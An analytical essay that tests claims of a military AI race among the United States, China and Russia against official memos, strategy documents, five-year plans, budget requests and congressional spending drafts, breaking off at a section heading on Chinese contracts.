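# The military AI race: do the great powers treat AI as a strategic necessity?

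## The three claims and the terms needed to judge them

Military AI is any military use of artificial intelligence, from sorting intelligence and planning strikes to guiding weapons and running logistics. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Belfer Center paper by a Harvard study group, dates the first significant American use to the 1990s, when a program called DART helped planners move personnel and supplies. Since the mid-2010s, many officials and analysts have described AI development as a contest between states that one side will win and the other will lose.

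People who frame military AI as a race tend to make three claims. The first is that leadership in AI is now one of the main things the great powers compete over. The second, the inevitability claim, is that no great power can stay out of this competition because its rivals will not. The third is that military AI is a decisive force multiplier, meaning that it lets the same soldiers and weapons achieve so much more that it changes who wins.

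Ferguson (2026) makes all three claims in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*. AI is becoming central to military power, he writes, and superpower status will require investment on the scale of the Cold War nuclear programmes. He calls treaties and pauses "both unwise and unlikely to succeed" because they need universal compliance and software is easy to hide. He also argues that the United States could have destroyed most of Iran's military assets in the 2026 war with tens of thousands of AI-enabled drones a day. But he also says that the United States has the world's most advanced AI ecosystem and lost that war, which he blames on an obsolete military. If he is right, leading in AI is not enough to win, and much depends on how armed forces use the technology.

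One of the claims can be true while another is false. Guided munitions, the bombs and missiles that steer themselves to a target, are an example. Robert Work, then deputy head of the Pentagon (the US defence department, also called the Department of War since September 2025), said in a 2015 speech that the United States had been the world's only great power for about 25 years after 1989. In that period, he said, it dominated this class of weapon and used it "to great effect in conventional campaigns" (Work, 2015, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*). If he is right, the weapons were decisive in conventional battle even though no other great power was competing with the United States over them.

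Work added that at least two large states were now spending heavily to catch up. If they succeeded and made these weapons the main object of their rivalry with Washington, the contest over them would be central. But the weapons would no longer decide who wins, since all the rivals would have them, and the rivals could still agree to cap their arsenals. The inevitability claim can also be true on its own. A state whose neighbours all own guided missiles may have no choice but to buy some, even if they give it no advantage and its main quarrels are about other things.

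### What military AI covers

A decision-support system gathers data and suggests targets or plans, but a person gives the order. Such systems speed up the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. According to the Belfer Center group, Israel's Lavender and Gospel use satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to propose targets. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that NATO announced in August 2026 that its version of the American Maven Smart System had reached full operational capability.

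Autonomy in weapons is a matter of degree. The most autonomous are lethal autonomous weapon systems, which the Belfer Center group defines as weapons designed to identify, select and engage targets without real-time supervision by a human operator. A drone that a soldier flies to a chosen target, and that steers itself only over the last stretch, does not meet this definition because a person chose the target. Defensive systems became highly autonomous years ago. Work gave the example of Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where an incoming missile will land and does not fire if it will hit empty ground. The machine decides because a person would not have time to. Work thought this acceptable in defence against attacks at machine speed, but insisted that only people should decide to use lethal force.

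General models are the newest of these systems. Developers train them on very broad data, so users can apply them to tasks they weren't specifically built for. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT are based on the transformer, a design Google introduced in a June 2017 paper. Armed forces can use general models to draft plans, write software or search an opponent's networks for weak points. The Belfer Center group cites researchers at Xi'an Technological University who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations.

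The Pentagon builds on frontier models, the most capable general models available at a given time. Their makers release many of them to the public, which makes them convenient to use but hard to keep from others. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that an adversary therefore doesn't need to break into Pentagon systems, because it can extract the logic of the public models underneath. The usual technique is distillation, which means putting many questions to a strong model and training another model on the answers.

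Findings about one of these technologies rarely carry over to another. For example, whether a language model gives sound advice in a simulated crisis has almost no bearing on whether a drone can recognise a tank through smoke. Many loose arguments about "AI in war" depend on ignoring this.

### The terms

Work borrowed his definition of a great power from the political scientist John Mearsheimer. It is a state with forces strong enough to seriously challenge the leading power in a full-scale conventional war, and with nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. In 2015 Work judged that Russia and China, if not yet great powers, were well on their way. The definition is narrow and purely military, and neither Ukraine nor Iran meets it. The two wars that supply most of what is known about modern AI in combat each set a great power against one of these weaker states, so they are only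 indirect evidence of what would happen between equals.

In an arms race, rivals build up forces against each other at an unusually fast rate, each reacting to the other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. High military spending alone is not enough. Two states that modernise at the ordinary pace, each for its own reasons, are not in an arms race, and neither are two companies competing for customers, even when one is American and the other Chinese.

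Many arms races stem from a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, a government might install AI to make its air defences react faster. Its neighbour, seeing an opponent that could now strike first and withstand retaliation, might then buy more missiles, even though neither state wanted a confrontation.

AI is also a general-purpose technology. Like electricity, and unlike a warhead or a submarine, it has many uses across the economy and the armed forces. Work said that in the 1970s the Pentagon could bet on advanced electronics knowing that the Soviet Union could not follow, whereas commercial firms drive AI technologies, "which means they'll be available to everybody". More recently, the Belfer Center group has noted that smaller states can license models they could never afford to build, and Chatham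 House (2026) thinks the boom in dual-use (civilian and military) AI may let smaller and middle powers catch up with the leaders. AI's range of uses also makes the race hard to measure, since a data centre that handles insurance claims this year could help to plan air strikes the next.

For "force multiplier" there is an official definition. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, whom Citizendium's *Force multiplier* quotes, apply the term to a capability that "significantly increases the combat potential" of a force and so makes success more likely. Some analysts put a number on it:

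multiplier = size of force needed without the technology ÷ size of force needed with it

In an example from Wikipedia's *Force multiplication*, if satellite navigation lets a force do the work of one five times as large, the multiplier is five. Suppose AI lets 20,000 soldiers do the work of 30,000, a multiplier of 1.5. That changes the result against an enemy that it would take 25,000 ordinary soldiers to beat, but not against one that it would take 60,000 to beat. If the enemy acquires the same multiplier, the balance returns to where it began. This arithmetic is crude, because fighting power is not a single number, but it shows why the size of a multiplier does not by itself determine whether it is decisive.

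Some writers have in mind a much bigger lead, a decisive strategic advantage, which would let its holder impose its will on every rival. They usually expect it to come from superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of the frontier laboratories expect models to keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power. On that assumption, according to Segal, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years and transform the whole strategic landscape, but this is not a given. An argument for racing that depends on superintelligence needs different evidence from one that depends on better drones.

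Finally, a strategic necessity is something a state believes it must have to stay secure, and for which it will give up other things it values. This willingness to sacrifice distinguishes a necessity from a government's many priorities.

### How the framing arose, 2014–2017

In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then US defence secretary, launched what became known as the Third Offset Strategy. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a set of technologies that makes up for an opponent's strengths. Battlefield nuclear weapons offset the Soviet advantage in numbers in the 1950s, and guided munitions did so from the 1970s. Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches ‘Offset Strategy’* (2014) gives Hagel's priorities as robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing. The list did not include artificial intelligence by name, although machines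 that can assess a situation for themselves plainly require it.

Work supplied the name a year later. In the December 2015 speech he told his audience that advances in AI and autonomy would make the new offset a reality, and he quoted a Pentagon advisory board as saying "We're already in this competition whether we like it or not", which is nearly the complete inevitability claim. He was franker than many who came after him about how little anyone knew. He said that the advisers could not scientifically prove that AI had reached a turning point, and that the United States "shouldn't count on a lasting advantage", though a few minutes later he asked Congress to help maintain one. In May 2016 remarks reported in DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he again presented the strategy as a hypothesis about what AI and autonomy would make possible. The Belfer Center group writes that AI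 was far from being a strategic military priority before 2017, but Work's speech suggests that the thinking, at least, was further along.

Four events in 2017, including the publication of the transformer paper, then gave the framing its familiar form. On 26 April Work signed the memo that founded Project Maven, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He justified the project by the need "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". The team's more modest first task was to have software detect and classify objects in drone video for the campaign against ISIS, an armed group rather than a great power.

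On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, released a national AI plan. The council wrote that AI "has become a new focus of international competition" and that the major developed countries were already treating it as a strategy for competitiveness and security (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. One of its six groups of tasks concerns military-civilian integration, including AI for command, decision-making and defence equipment. Some passages support reading the plan as a bid for military supremacy, but that reading overlooks the many passages on factories, hospitals, courts, traffic and care for the elderly.

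The most famous sentence comes from Vladimir Putin, who told schoolchildren on 1 September that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". He was giving an open lesson for the start of the Russian school year, which more than a million pupils were expected to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). The Associated Press also reported that he went on to call a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and to say that Russia would share its knowledge with other nations. Some outlets nonetheless turned the remark into a Russian plan to take over the world, as Meyer (2017) noted within days in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. The Belfer Center paper opens with the "ruler of the world" sentence but omits the warning against monopoly.

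### What would count for and against each claim

The claim that AI leadership is a central contest among the great powers is about priorities, and speeches are weak evidence of priorities. The claim gains support if governments make sacrifices for leadership, such as diverting money from ships and aircraft, forgoing profitable exports, or making concessions in other disputes. It loses support if spending on military AI remains small compared with spending on older weapons, or if governments would trade the technology away for a good enough offer. The number of contestants matters as well. Segal describes a contest between the United States and China, with private laboratories increasingly rivalling states in power, and Ferguson thinks Russia lags badly in everything from chips to models. If only two states can seriously compete, "a bilateral rivalry" is a more accurate description than "a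 contest among the great powers".

Even if every great power builds military AI, that is not evidence for the inevitability claim, because we would expect the same if they could have held back but chose not to. The useful cases are those in which a state did hold back, by delaying a system or keeping to an agreement. The claim is stronger if the state then faced a threat it could not meet and had to reverse course, and weaker if it stayed as secure as before or its rivals matched its restraint. A reliable way to verify an agreement would also weaken the claim, since Ferguson's case against treaties rests largely on the lack of one. Officials' statements that they have no choice are poor evidence, because a government that believes its rival will race has a reason to race itself, even if that belief is initially false.

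The best guide to judging whether military AI is a decisive multiplier is Andrew Lohn's September 2026 analysis for CSET, *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*. Lohn argues that developing and deploying better AI is only the first step. The AI must then yield a specific advantage, and someone must have a workable account of how that advantage leads to victory despite the adversary's efforts to prevent it. An advantage may be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive. Lohn expects some to be decisive, but he expects enemy countermeasures and bottlenecks unrelated to AI to limit their number. Targets found per day or hours saved by planners can therefore show an advantage, but not that it is decisive. Evidence of decisiveness would be a force that achieved its war aims with AI where a similar force without it had failed, and that kept its advantage after the enemy adapted.

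A force that used AI widely and still missed its aims would be evidence against the claim that AI is decisive. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, reads the Iran war this way, as another failure of strategic air power, even though it had AI's help this time. Ferguson looks at the same war and sees a military with too little of the right sort of AI. Both readings are possible, but Ferguson's risks making the claim impossible to disprove, because if every defeat proves that the loser needed more AI, no defeat can count against the technology. A fair assessment would consider which systems the losing side had in service, and at what scale. The result is evidence against the decisiveness of those systems, but it doesn't show what a drone force that nobody had built might have done.

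## What the American, Chinese and Russian governments say

The most explicit American text on military AI is a six-page memorandum dated 9 January 2026, which the Department of War (2026) released that month. In it Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, orders every part of the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He describes the change as a race, driven by the pace of commercial AI. By AI-first he means that staff should rebuild each existing routine the way they would have designed it with today's AI, rather than just add software to it.

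Hegseth starts with seven "pace-setting projects", which cover fighting, intelligence and office work.

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Fighting | Elite units and technology firms try out ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Fighting | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain |
| Ender's Foundry | Fighting | Better simulations, to stay ahead of opponents who use AI |
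| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Move deterrence from fixed postures to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Give commercial models to all three million staff, at every level of secrecy |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | Work out how to build and deploy AI agents for administration |

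The wording of Project Grant is too vague for outsiders to tell what it will do. Open Arsenal is clearer, but its "hours" are far from ordinary practice. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article for the US Army War College, puts the usual time from concept to deployment in Western defence programmes at five to ten years. Hours might be possible for a software update, but are unlikely for hardware with a motor or a warhead.

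The administrative orders give each project one leader, who must report progress to the deputy secretary every month and show users a first version within six months. Every military department, command and agency has 30 days to name at least three further projects. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models in future. That rule makes the Pentagon rely on products that its rivals can often use too, which is the weakness Elbaum pointed to. If rivals can distil the same models, the remaining American lead lies in private data and skill in using the models. Hegseth seems to see this, since he lists two decades of operational data "that no other military can replicate" among the country's advantages.

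Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth writes that moving too slowly is a bigger risk for the Pentagon than "imperfect alignment", a term he does not define. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what its designers and users intend. If he means that, he is willing to field systems that may sometimes behave in ways nobody wanted. But managers also use the word to mean agreement between departments, and the surrounding sentences, which are about learning speed and adoption rates, don't rule that out. Which meaning he intended matters less given the rest of the memo, where he lists testing and certification among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers", tells them to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

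Within 180 days, officials must write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, and the Pentagon must use models whose suppliers' policies don't limit lawful military uses. A company that bans the use of its model for targeting, for instance, would have to drop the ban or lose the business. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI are also subject to a funding review.

Hegseth describes a race in the memo but names no rival. He writes of "adversaries" and "the enemy" and leaves some initiatives to a classified annex. He takes the race as given and does not argue that the United States has no choice but to take part. He also says little about whether AI decides wars, though he calls cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables". He wants to allocate money mainly by how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Usage is easier to count than the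 effect on missions, but a headquarters can raise it without getting better at fighting.

Three months later the Department of the Air Force (2026), which also runs the Space Force, issued its own strategy for carrying out the order, cleared for publication on 17 April. It also calls for an "AI-first force" and suppliers who permit any lawful use. Troy Meink, the air force secretary, writes in the foreword that adversaries "are investing heavily to erode our advantage", but gives no figures. The strategy applies the term "force multiplier" to all five of its mission areas, which range from decisions in battle to aircraft maintenance and personnel management. Its one real argument for necessity is that some threats are now "too fast, too numerous, and too complex for human operators to manage alone". This is persuasive for missile defence, where the same reasoning produced Iron Dome, but has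 little bearing on personnel management, where a slower system only costs money.

### Dominance or a "decent peace"

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". Its opening line describes the country as racing other nations for "global dominance" in AI. The introduction, signed by three officials, says America must win this race "just like" the space race. One of the three, David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, put the military stake more directly in the accompanying White House release, writing that the country "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power.

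The comparison with space is awkward because the space race had an obvious finish, the Moon landing of 1969. Hegseth expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future", and a government that races indefinitely can stay ahead but never win.

Only two of the Action Plan's 30 policy headings specifically concern military or intelligence use. The rest cover subjects such as power grids, open models, worker training, exports and faked court evidence. The plan argues that whichever country has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. It says the main obstacle is slow adoption in large organisations, not necessarily a shortage of better models. It proposes agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. It also calls for regular assessments of how far American, rival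 and enemy security services have adopted AI, which would reduce the guesswork about who is ahead. It wants military AI to be "secure and reliable" as well as quick to arrive. Six months later, Hegseth gave much less weight to security and reliability.

On 13 September 2026, Trump told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep the lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The day before, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down. Trump accepted that some regulation was needed, without giving specifics, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. Because the slogan does not specify what counts as winning, no event could show that it was wrong.

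The country's main defence document, the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), mentions AI only once, as an example of the new technology that the arms industry should adopt. It appeared on 23 January, two weeks after the memo, and repeats the memo's slogan about replacing "utopian idealism" with hard-nosed realism, but the AI race is not among its four tasks. These are, in order, to defend the homeland, deter China, get allies to carry more of the burden, and rebuild the arms industry. The stated goal towards China is to prevent it from dominating the United States or its allies, and the strategy expressly rules out trying to dominate China. The aim is a balance of power in the Indo-Pacific that allows everyone "a decent peace".

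The defence strategy promises terms that China "can also accept and live under". That is hard to reconcile with Trump's preface to the Action Plan, which calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and so would leave China permanently behind. The two are compatible if the United States wants technological dominance only as a means to a modest end in Asia. But Chinese planners cannot know that an America with a commanding lead in AI would stop there, and this uncertainty drives a security dilemma.

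Analysts disagree about how much China's second place means. Ruzic calls it a demotion, since the 2022 strategy called China the "pacing challenge", the rival against which the Pentagon measures itself. In *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy*, Allport (2026) compares the text with those of 2018 and 2022 and concludes that it is still about China and Taiwan, despite the differences in tone. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* notes both a marked change in how the Pentagon discusses China and a continued emphasis on deterring it.

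The strategy's details support Allport's view. It describes China as the most powerful state relative to the United States since the 19th century, and commits American forces to a strong defence along the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. It describes Russia as a "persistent but manageable threat" to NATO's eastern members, and one that European allies should take the lead in handling. The strategy therefore supports the idea that China is America's main military rival much more than the idea that the two are competing over AI.

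### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military planners divide modernisation into three layers. Mechanization supplies the vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects them with sensors and networks. Intelligentization brings AI into command, weapons and planning. Planners expect a future kind of war, intelligentized warfare, in which this third layer matters most. China's 2019 defence white paper said such warfare was "on the horizon". It also warned of "technology surprise" by others and conceded that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries.

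China's current five-year plan, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026, treats intelligentization as a current task. It is available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The plan calls for developing all three layers at the same time. It promises to "fast-track" unmanned, intelligent combat forces and the means to counter an enemy's, and to use better networks and data to build "an intelligent military system".

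Janes, the defence publisher, reads the plan as prioritising the PLA's move to intelligentized warfare. ICAS's *China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan*, which analyses the version Beijing released in October 2025, goes further, arguing that intelligentized capabilities increasingly define China's strategic posture, so that its deterrence no longer rests on nuclear weapons alone. The final text supports Janes more than ICAS. Two of its 62 chapters cover the military, and the section on combat capabilities begins with strategic deterrence forces, which China needs with or without AI. That section then covers intelligent forces alongside logistics, conventional weapons and training, and the next deals with budget reform and discipline.

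In the same chapters, the planners promise better channels for the military to adopt civilian technology and require all major infrastructure to meet defence needs. This is part of what analysts call military-civil fusion. Ruzic thinks it lets China combine the technical depth of Western forces with the speed that Russia learned in Ukraine, and warns that the United States cannot match China's resources by spending more. He says he deduced this model from outward signs because Chinese institutions are opaque. Parts of it seem exaggerated. For example, he credits China with "unlimited defense budgets", but the planners tell the armed forces to build with "thrift and diligence".

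A more aggressive doctrine appears in military journalism. In May 2023 and again in September 2025, Wang Ronghui set out a theory of "dissipative warfare" in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper. According to Ruzic, Wang wants to create growing disorder in an enemy's military, political and economic systems through a continuous loop of sensing, deciding, acting and checking the result. Ruzic says that Wang sees an opportunity in the time Western forces spend on human review, certification and audits, and that Chinese forces would try to act before those reviews finish. Wang's articles are evidence that the military press takes such ideas seriously, but they are not orders, and essays by individual American officers would likewise give a very uneven picture of American strategy.

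If Ruzic reads Wang correctly, though, Wang and Hegseth both see slow review as an American weakness. Hegseth wants to cut the reviews back, which would close the gap that Wang hopes to use and give Chinese officers a reason to shorten their own. Neither text shows that either government has responded to the other in this way, but the reasoning on both sides would fit an arms race in speed.

### Superintelligence or wider use

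China's civilian AI policy promotes wider use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The policy orders provinces and ministries to bring AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. More than 70% of the relevant market or population should have adopted smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are loose because the devices include phones, cars and household appliances. Defence is not one of the six fields, although the council mentions using AI for "maintaining and shaping national security".

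A commentary in the South China Morning Post says that the policy stops short of pursuing artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses humans. But the writer thinks the policy's attention to basic capabilities reveals ambitions well beyond immediate applications. The policy does call for research on the underlying design of models and for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, which go beyond what a government needs for applications such as hospital chatbots.

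The five-year plan goes a little further. Its chapter on computing speaks of "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", and elsewhere the plan aims to secure the initiative in "fierce international competition". "General AI" may not mean human-level intelligence here, because the usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean AI that serves many purposes. The plan sets no date for reaching it and no measure of success. The phrase appears in a sentence that also encourages work on agents, robots and swarms. For very large computing clusters, the plan promises only feasibility studies.

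The argument that China is bidding for leadership rests on the plan's wider tone. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) cites the promise of "extraordinary measures" to support China's effort to lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. It also quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who recalls that five years earlier Chinese science officials talked mostly of catching up with the United States. ICAS believes that American export controls helped to entrench the drive for AI and advanced manufacturing. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that official ambitions in high technology go back decades, which suggests that much of the effort would have happened without them. By contrast, Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, with the analysts Kyle Chan and R. David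 Edelman, starts from the view that the two countries are following different AI strategies.

Judging only by these texts, China is pursuing both wider use of AI and general AI, but with far more emphasis on wider use, which has targets, deadlines and a long list of sectors. General AI is mentioned in only one clause. China could still have a major general AI project, since a government might say less about the work it considers most sensitive. The United States differs less from China than people often suppose. Hegseth's memo is entirely about adoption and never mentions superintelligence, and the Action Plan criticizes slow adoption much as Chinese planners do.

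### Russia and the middle powers

Russian policy since 2017 looks more like a precaution against depending on others than the drive to lead that Putin's line about the ruler of the world suggests. The national AI strategy he approved in 2019 and revised in 2024 lists a leading world position among its goals, but deals mainly with the economy, science and public services. In November 2023 he called Western dominance of the technology unacceptable and dangerous, echoing his 2017 warning against monopoly.

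The military documents contain less about AI. Russia's military doctrine of December 2014 lists drones and robotic weapons among the features of modern war but does not single out AI. The defence ministry set up a department for AI in 2022, and Russia formed a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2025. Practice has moved faster than doctrine. According to Ruzic, the makers of the Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, change the design within weeks of complaints from operators. Sanctions have pushed them to use smuggled Western parts, including small Nvidia computers for autonomous targeting. A scout drone from the same company now detects and tracks targets automatically.

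Russia is using all this AI in a war it is already fighting, which shows little about whether it is trying to build the world's best models. Even Russian state media can present the race to build them as one between the United States and China. In August 2026, RIA Novosti's *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026) (in English, "China could overtake the US in the AI technology race, the Pentagon says") reported a warning from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that the United States would endanger its military and economic superiority if it did not lead, and that the outcome might decide whether the American or the Chinese model of development prevails. A single news item does not establish government policy, but this one is consistent with the rest of the record. Russia's government appears to regard AI in weapons as something it needs,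 but there is little sign that it expects to win a race for AI leadership.

Britain, France and India do not claim that they will win either. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy aimed to make its forces the most effective users of AI "for our size". Ruzic reports that Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, wants to cut the time it takes to buy equipment from six years to two and has called Ukraine "a laboratory for war". France created a military AI agency in 2024 and emphasises sovereignty, meaning systems that it can build and run without foreign permission. In July 2022 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, quoted Putin's sentence and replied that India did not want to rule the world but needed AI so that nobody else could think of ruling India. All three governments accept that staying out would be dangerous, as the inevitability claim holds, but they can do so without believing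 that one state will win and the others lose.

### Orders, audiences and beliefs

Official texts are most reliable when they give instructions. Hegseth's memo assigns tasks to particular offices and sets dates, and at least one department adopted its language, in the air force strategy. The State Council addressed "AI Plus" to every province and ministry. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* says that a defence strategy brings coherence to the vast American defence establishment, "at least in theory", and that this one structures the 2027 budget. The purchases governments then make and the sales they block are a better test of how much weight these texts deserve.

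These public statements are a poor guide to what leaders privately believe, because they are written for so many audiences. Meink's warning about adversaries who are "investing heavily" would help the air force in Congress whether or not it was accurate, and admitting in a white paper to lagging behind helps the PLA make its case for money. The American strategy is also meant partly to deter China by persuading it that an attack would fail, which a secret document could not do. China's State Council has other readers in mind when it calls AI "an international public good" and offers help to poorer countries. CSIS mentions reports that arguments inside the administration about China, during trade talks, delayed the release of both the defence strategy and the national security strategy it supports. The mild wording about a "decent peace" may therefore reflect either a settled view of China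 or the state of those talks in the autumn of 2025, and the text alone is not enough to tell which.

An order also doesn't show that anyone has carried it out. The deadlines for the first demonstrations and the new contract terms fell in July 2026. Meeting them would show that the Pentagon can move quickly, but not that its forces fight better. The Department of War memo gives some reason to doubt that such orders are carried out. In it, Hegseth tells every part of the Pentagon to hand over a catalogue of its data within 30 days, because AI systems are of little use without the data. A memorandum of May 2021 had already ordered them to set up and maintain those catalogues.

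## What governments spend, buy and restrict

If leaders regard military AI as a strategic necessity, their budgets and export rules should show what they have given up for it.

The United States publishes the most detail about its spending. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Department of War asked Congress for $1.45 trillion. Its *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists the largest AI budget items under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy".

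| Line | What it pays for | Request | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | Drones, defences against them, supply and training | $53.6 billion | 3.7% |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | Data centres, many of them government-owned, and computers for use in the field | $46.0 billion | 3.2% |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | Secret | $2.4 billion | 0.2% |
| Pace-setting projects | Extra money for the projects in Hegseth's January memo | $0.5 billion | 0.03% |
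| All four | | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |

Much of the drone money has little to do with AI. It includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned craft for air, land and sea, $14.4 billion to protect more than 250 sites from enemy drones, and $13.5 billion for a supply network of leased depots and shipping containers. The Pentagon would need most of this even if a person steered every drone. The part closest to AI is $4.5 billion for software that lets autonomous machines work together. Adding only that to the three lines with AI in their names gives about $53 billion, or 3.7% of the request.

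The projects at the top of Hegseth's memo get surprisingly little money. The package includes an extra $500 million for them, less than the $870 million it provides for school vouchers for military families, though the projects may also draw on other budgets. The package also includes more for critical minerals than for AI computing.

Whether AI's share of defence spending is growing depends on how it is counted. The 2027 request for drones and counter-drone technology is more than $74 billion, which ExecutiveGov describes as triple the 2026 level, implying about $25 billion in 2026. According to the Office of Management and Budget, total defence funding was about $1 trillion in 2026 and would be $1.5 trillion in 2027, so the share spent on these technologies would double from about 2.5% to 5%. Trimble reported in *Debrief* that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is to manage the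 Drone Dominance money, began in late 2025 with about $225 million. It would now receive $54.6 billion.

However, the budget analyst Todd Harrison points out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* that the group's $53.6 billion is meant to last five years. If a fifth of it is allotted to 2027, the drone total for that year falls to about $32 billion, roughly a quarter more than in 2026. Drones would then take a smaller share of the whole defence budget, which would grow by 44%.

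Maven Smart System, the targeting software that American forces used in the Iran war, has a much smaller budget. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the 2027 request for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network, at a combined $2.3 billion. That is 0.16% of the total, and not much more than the $1.9 billion that senators want to add for one extra destroyer. But in March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. This suggests a longer commitment than a large one-time request does.

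The Pentagon may care a great deal about AI even though it spends a small share of its budget on it, because software costs little to copy and private companies pay for most of the development of frontier models. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts five American companies' share of the world's AI computing power at 71% at the end of 2025. A military that can rent what those companies build could come to depend on AI while spending very little on it. Budget shares are therefore a poor measure of how much AI matters. They are a better measure of how much a government has given up for AI, which is almost nothing when a budget request raises spending on nearly everything at once.

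### What Congress was willing to fund

All $102.5 billion is in a one-time package of $350 billion that the White House hoped to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. Republicans had used it in July 2025 to give defence about $157 billion (CSIS, *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*). A second success looked doubtful early on. When a lawmaker asked Hegseth how he would fund the autonomous warfare group if the package stalled, he offered no backup plan (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Pentagon’s Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns*). By August three of the four defence committees had drafted their bills, and none of them had taken up the $350 billion (Forecast International, *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans*, 2026). In November Mike Rogers, the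 Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a package of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

That forced a choice, and in the same month Republican senators published a draft bill that moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the ordinary annual budget. What they kept suggests their priorities. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts, 93% of the $43.4 billion the White House had requested. It also lists $9.4 billion of the $17.5 billion requested for the Golden Dome missile shield, and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter. The autonomous warfare group gets an extra $3 billion, which is 6% of the $53.6 billion, or 28% of one year's portion. Munitions, Golden Dome and the F-35 take about $56 billion of the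 $69 billion, so little can be left for the $46 billion of AI computing.

The Senate's draft defence appropriations bill for 2027 provides $6.2 billion in total for drones and counter-drone systems, compared with $42 billion for ships and $47.2 billion for additional munitions. Senators kept the bill's total almost exactly at the White House's annual request, so other programmes must lose money to pay for these additions. Congress is willing to make such cuts, but mainly for missiles. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* explains this priority by saying that operations in 2026 exposed how low American munitions stocks are.

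The draft is weaker evidence than a law would be, because the final figures for 2027 are still open. *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill* (Heckman, 2026) reports that a temporary measure funds the government only until 11 December. The senators also object less to drones than to paying for them with one-time money. They note that the Pentagon had committed only half of the July 2025 funds almost a year later, and they argue that manufacturers will not build factories for orders that may never be repeated. A senator could vote to start with $3 billion and still believe that autonomous weapons are essential, but that vote would be harder to reconcile with a belief that the United States must have them at once, regardless of the effect on older weapons.

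### Counting Chinese contracts

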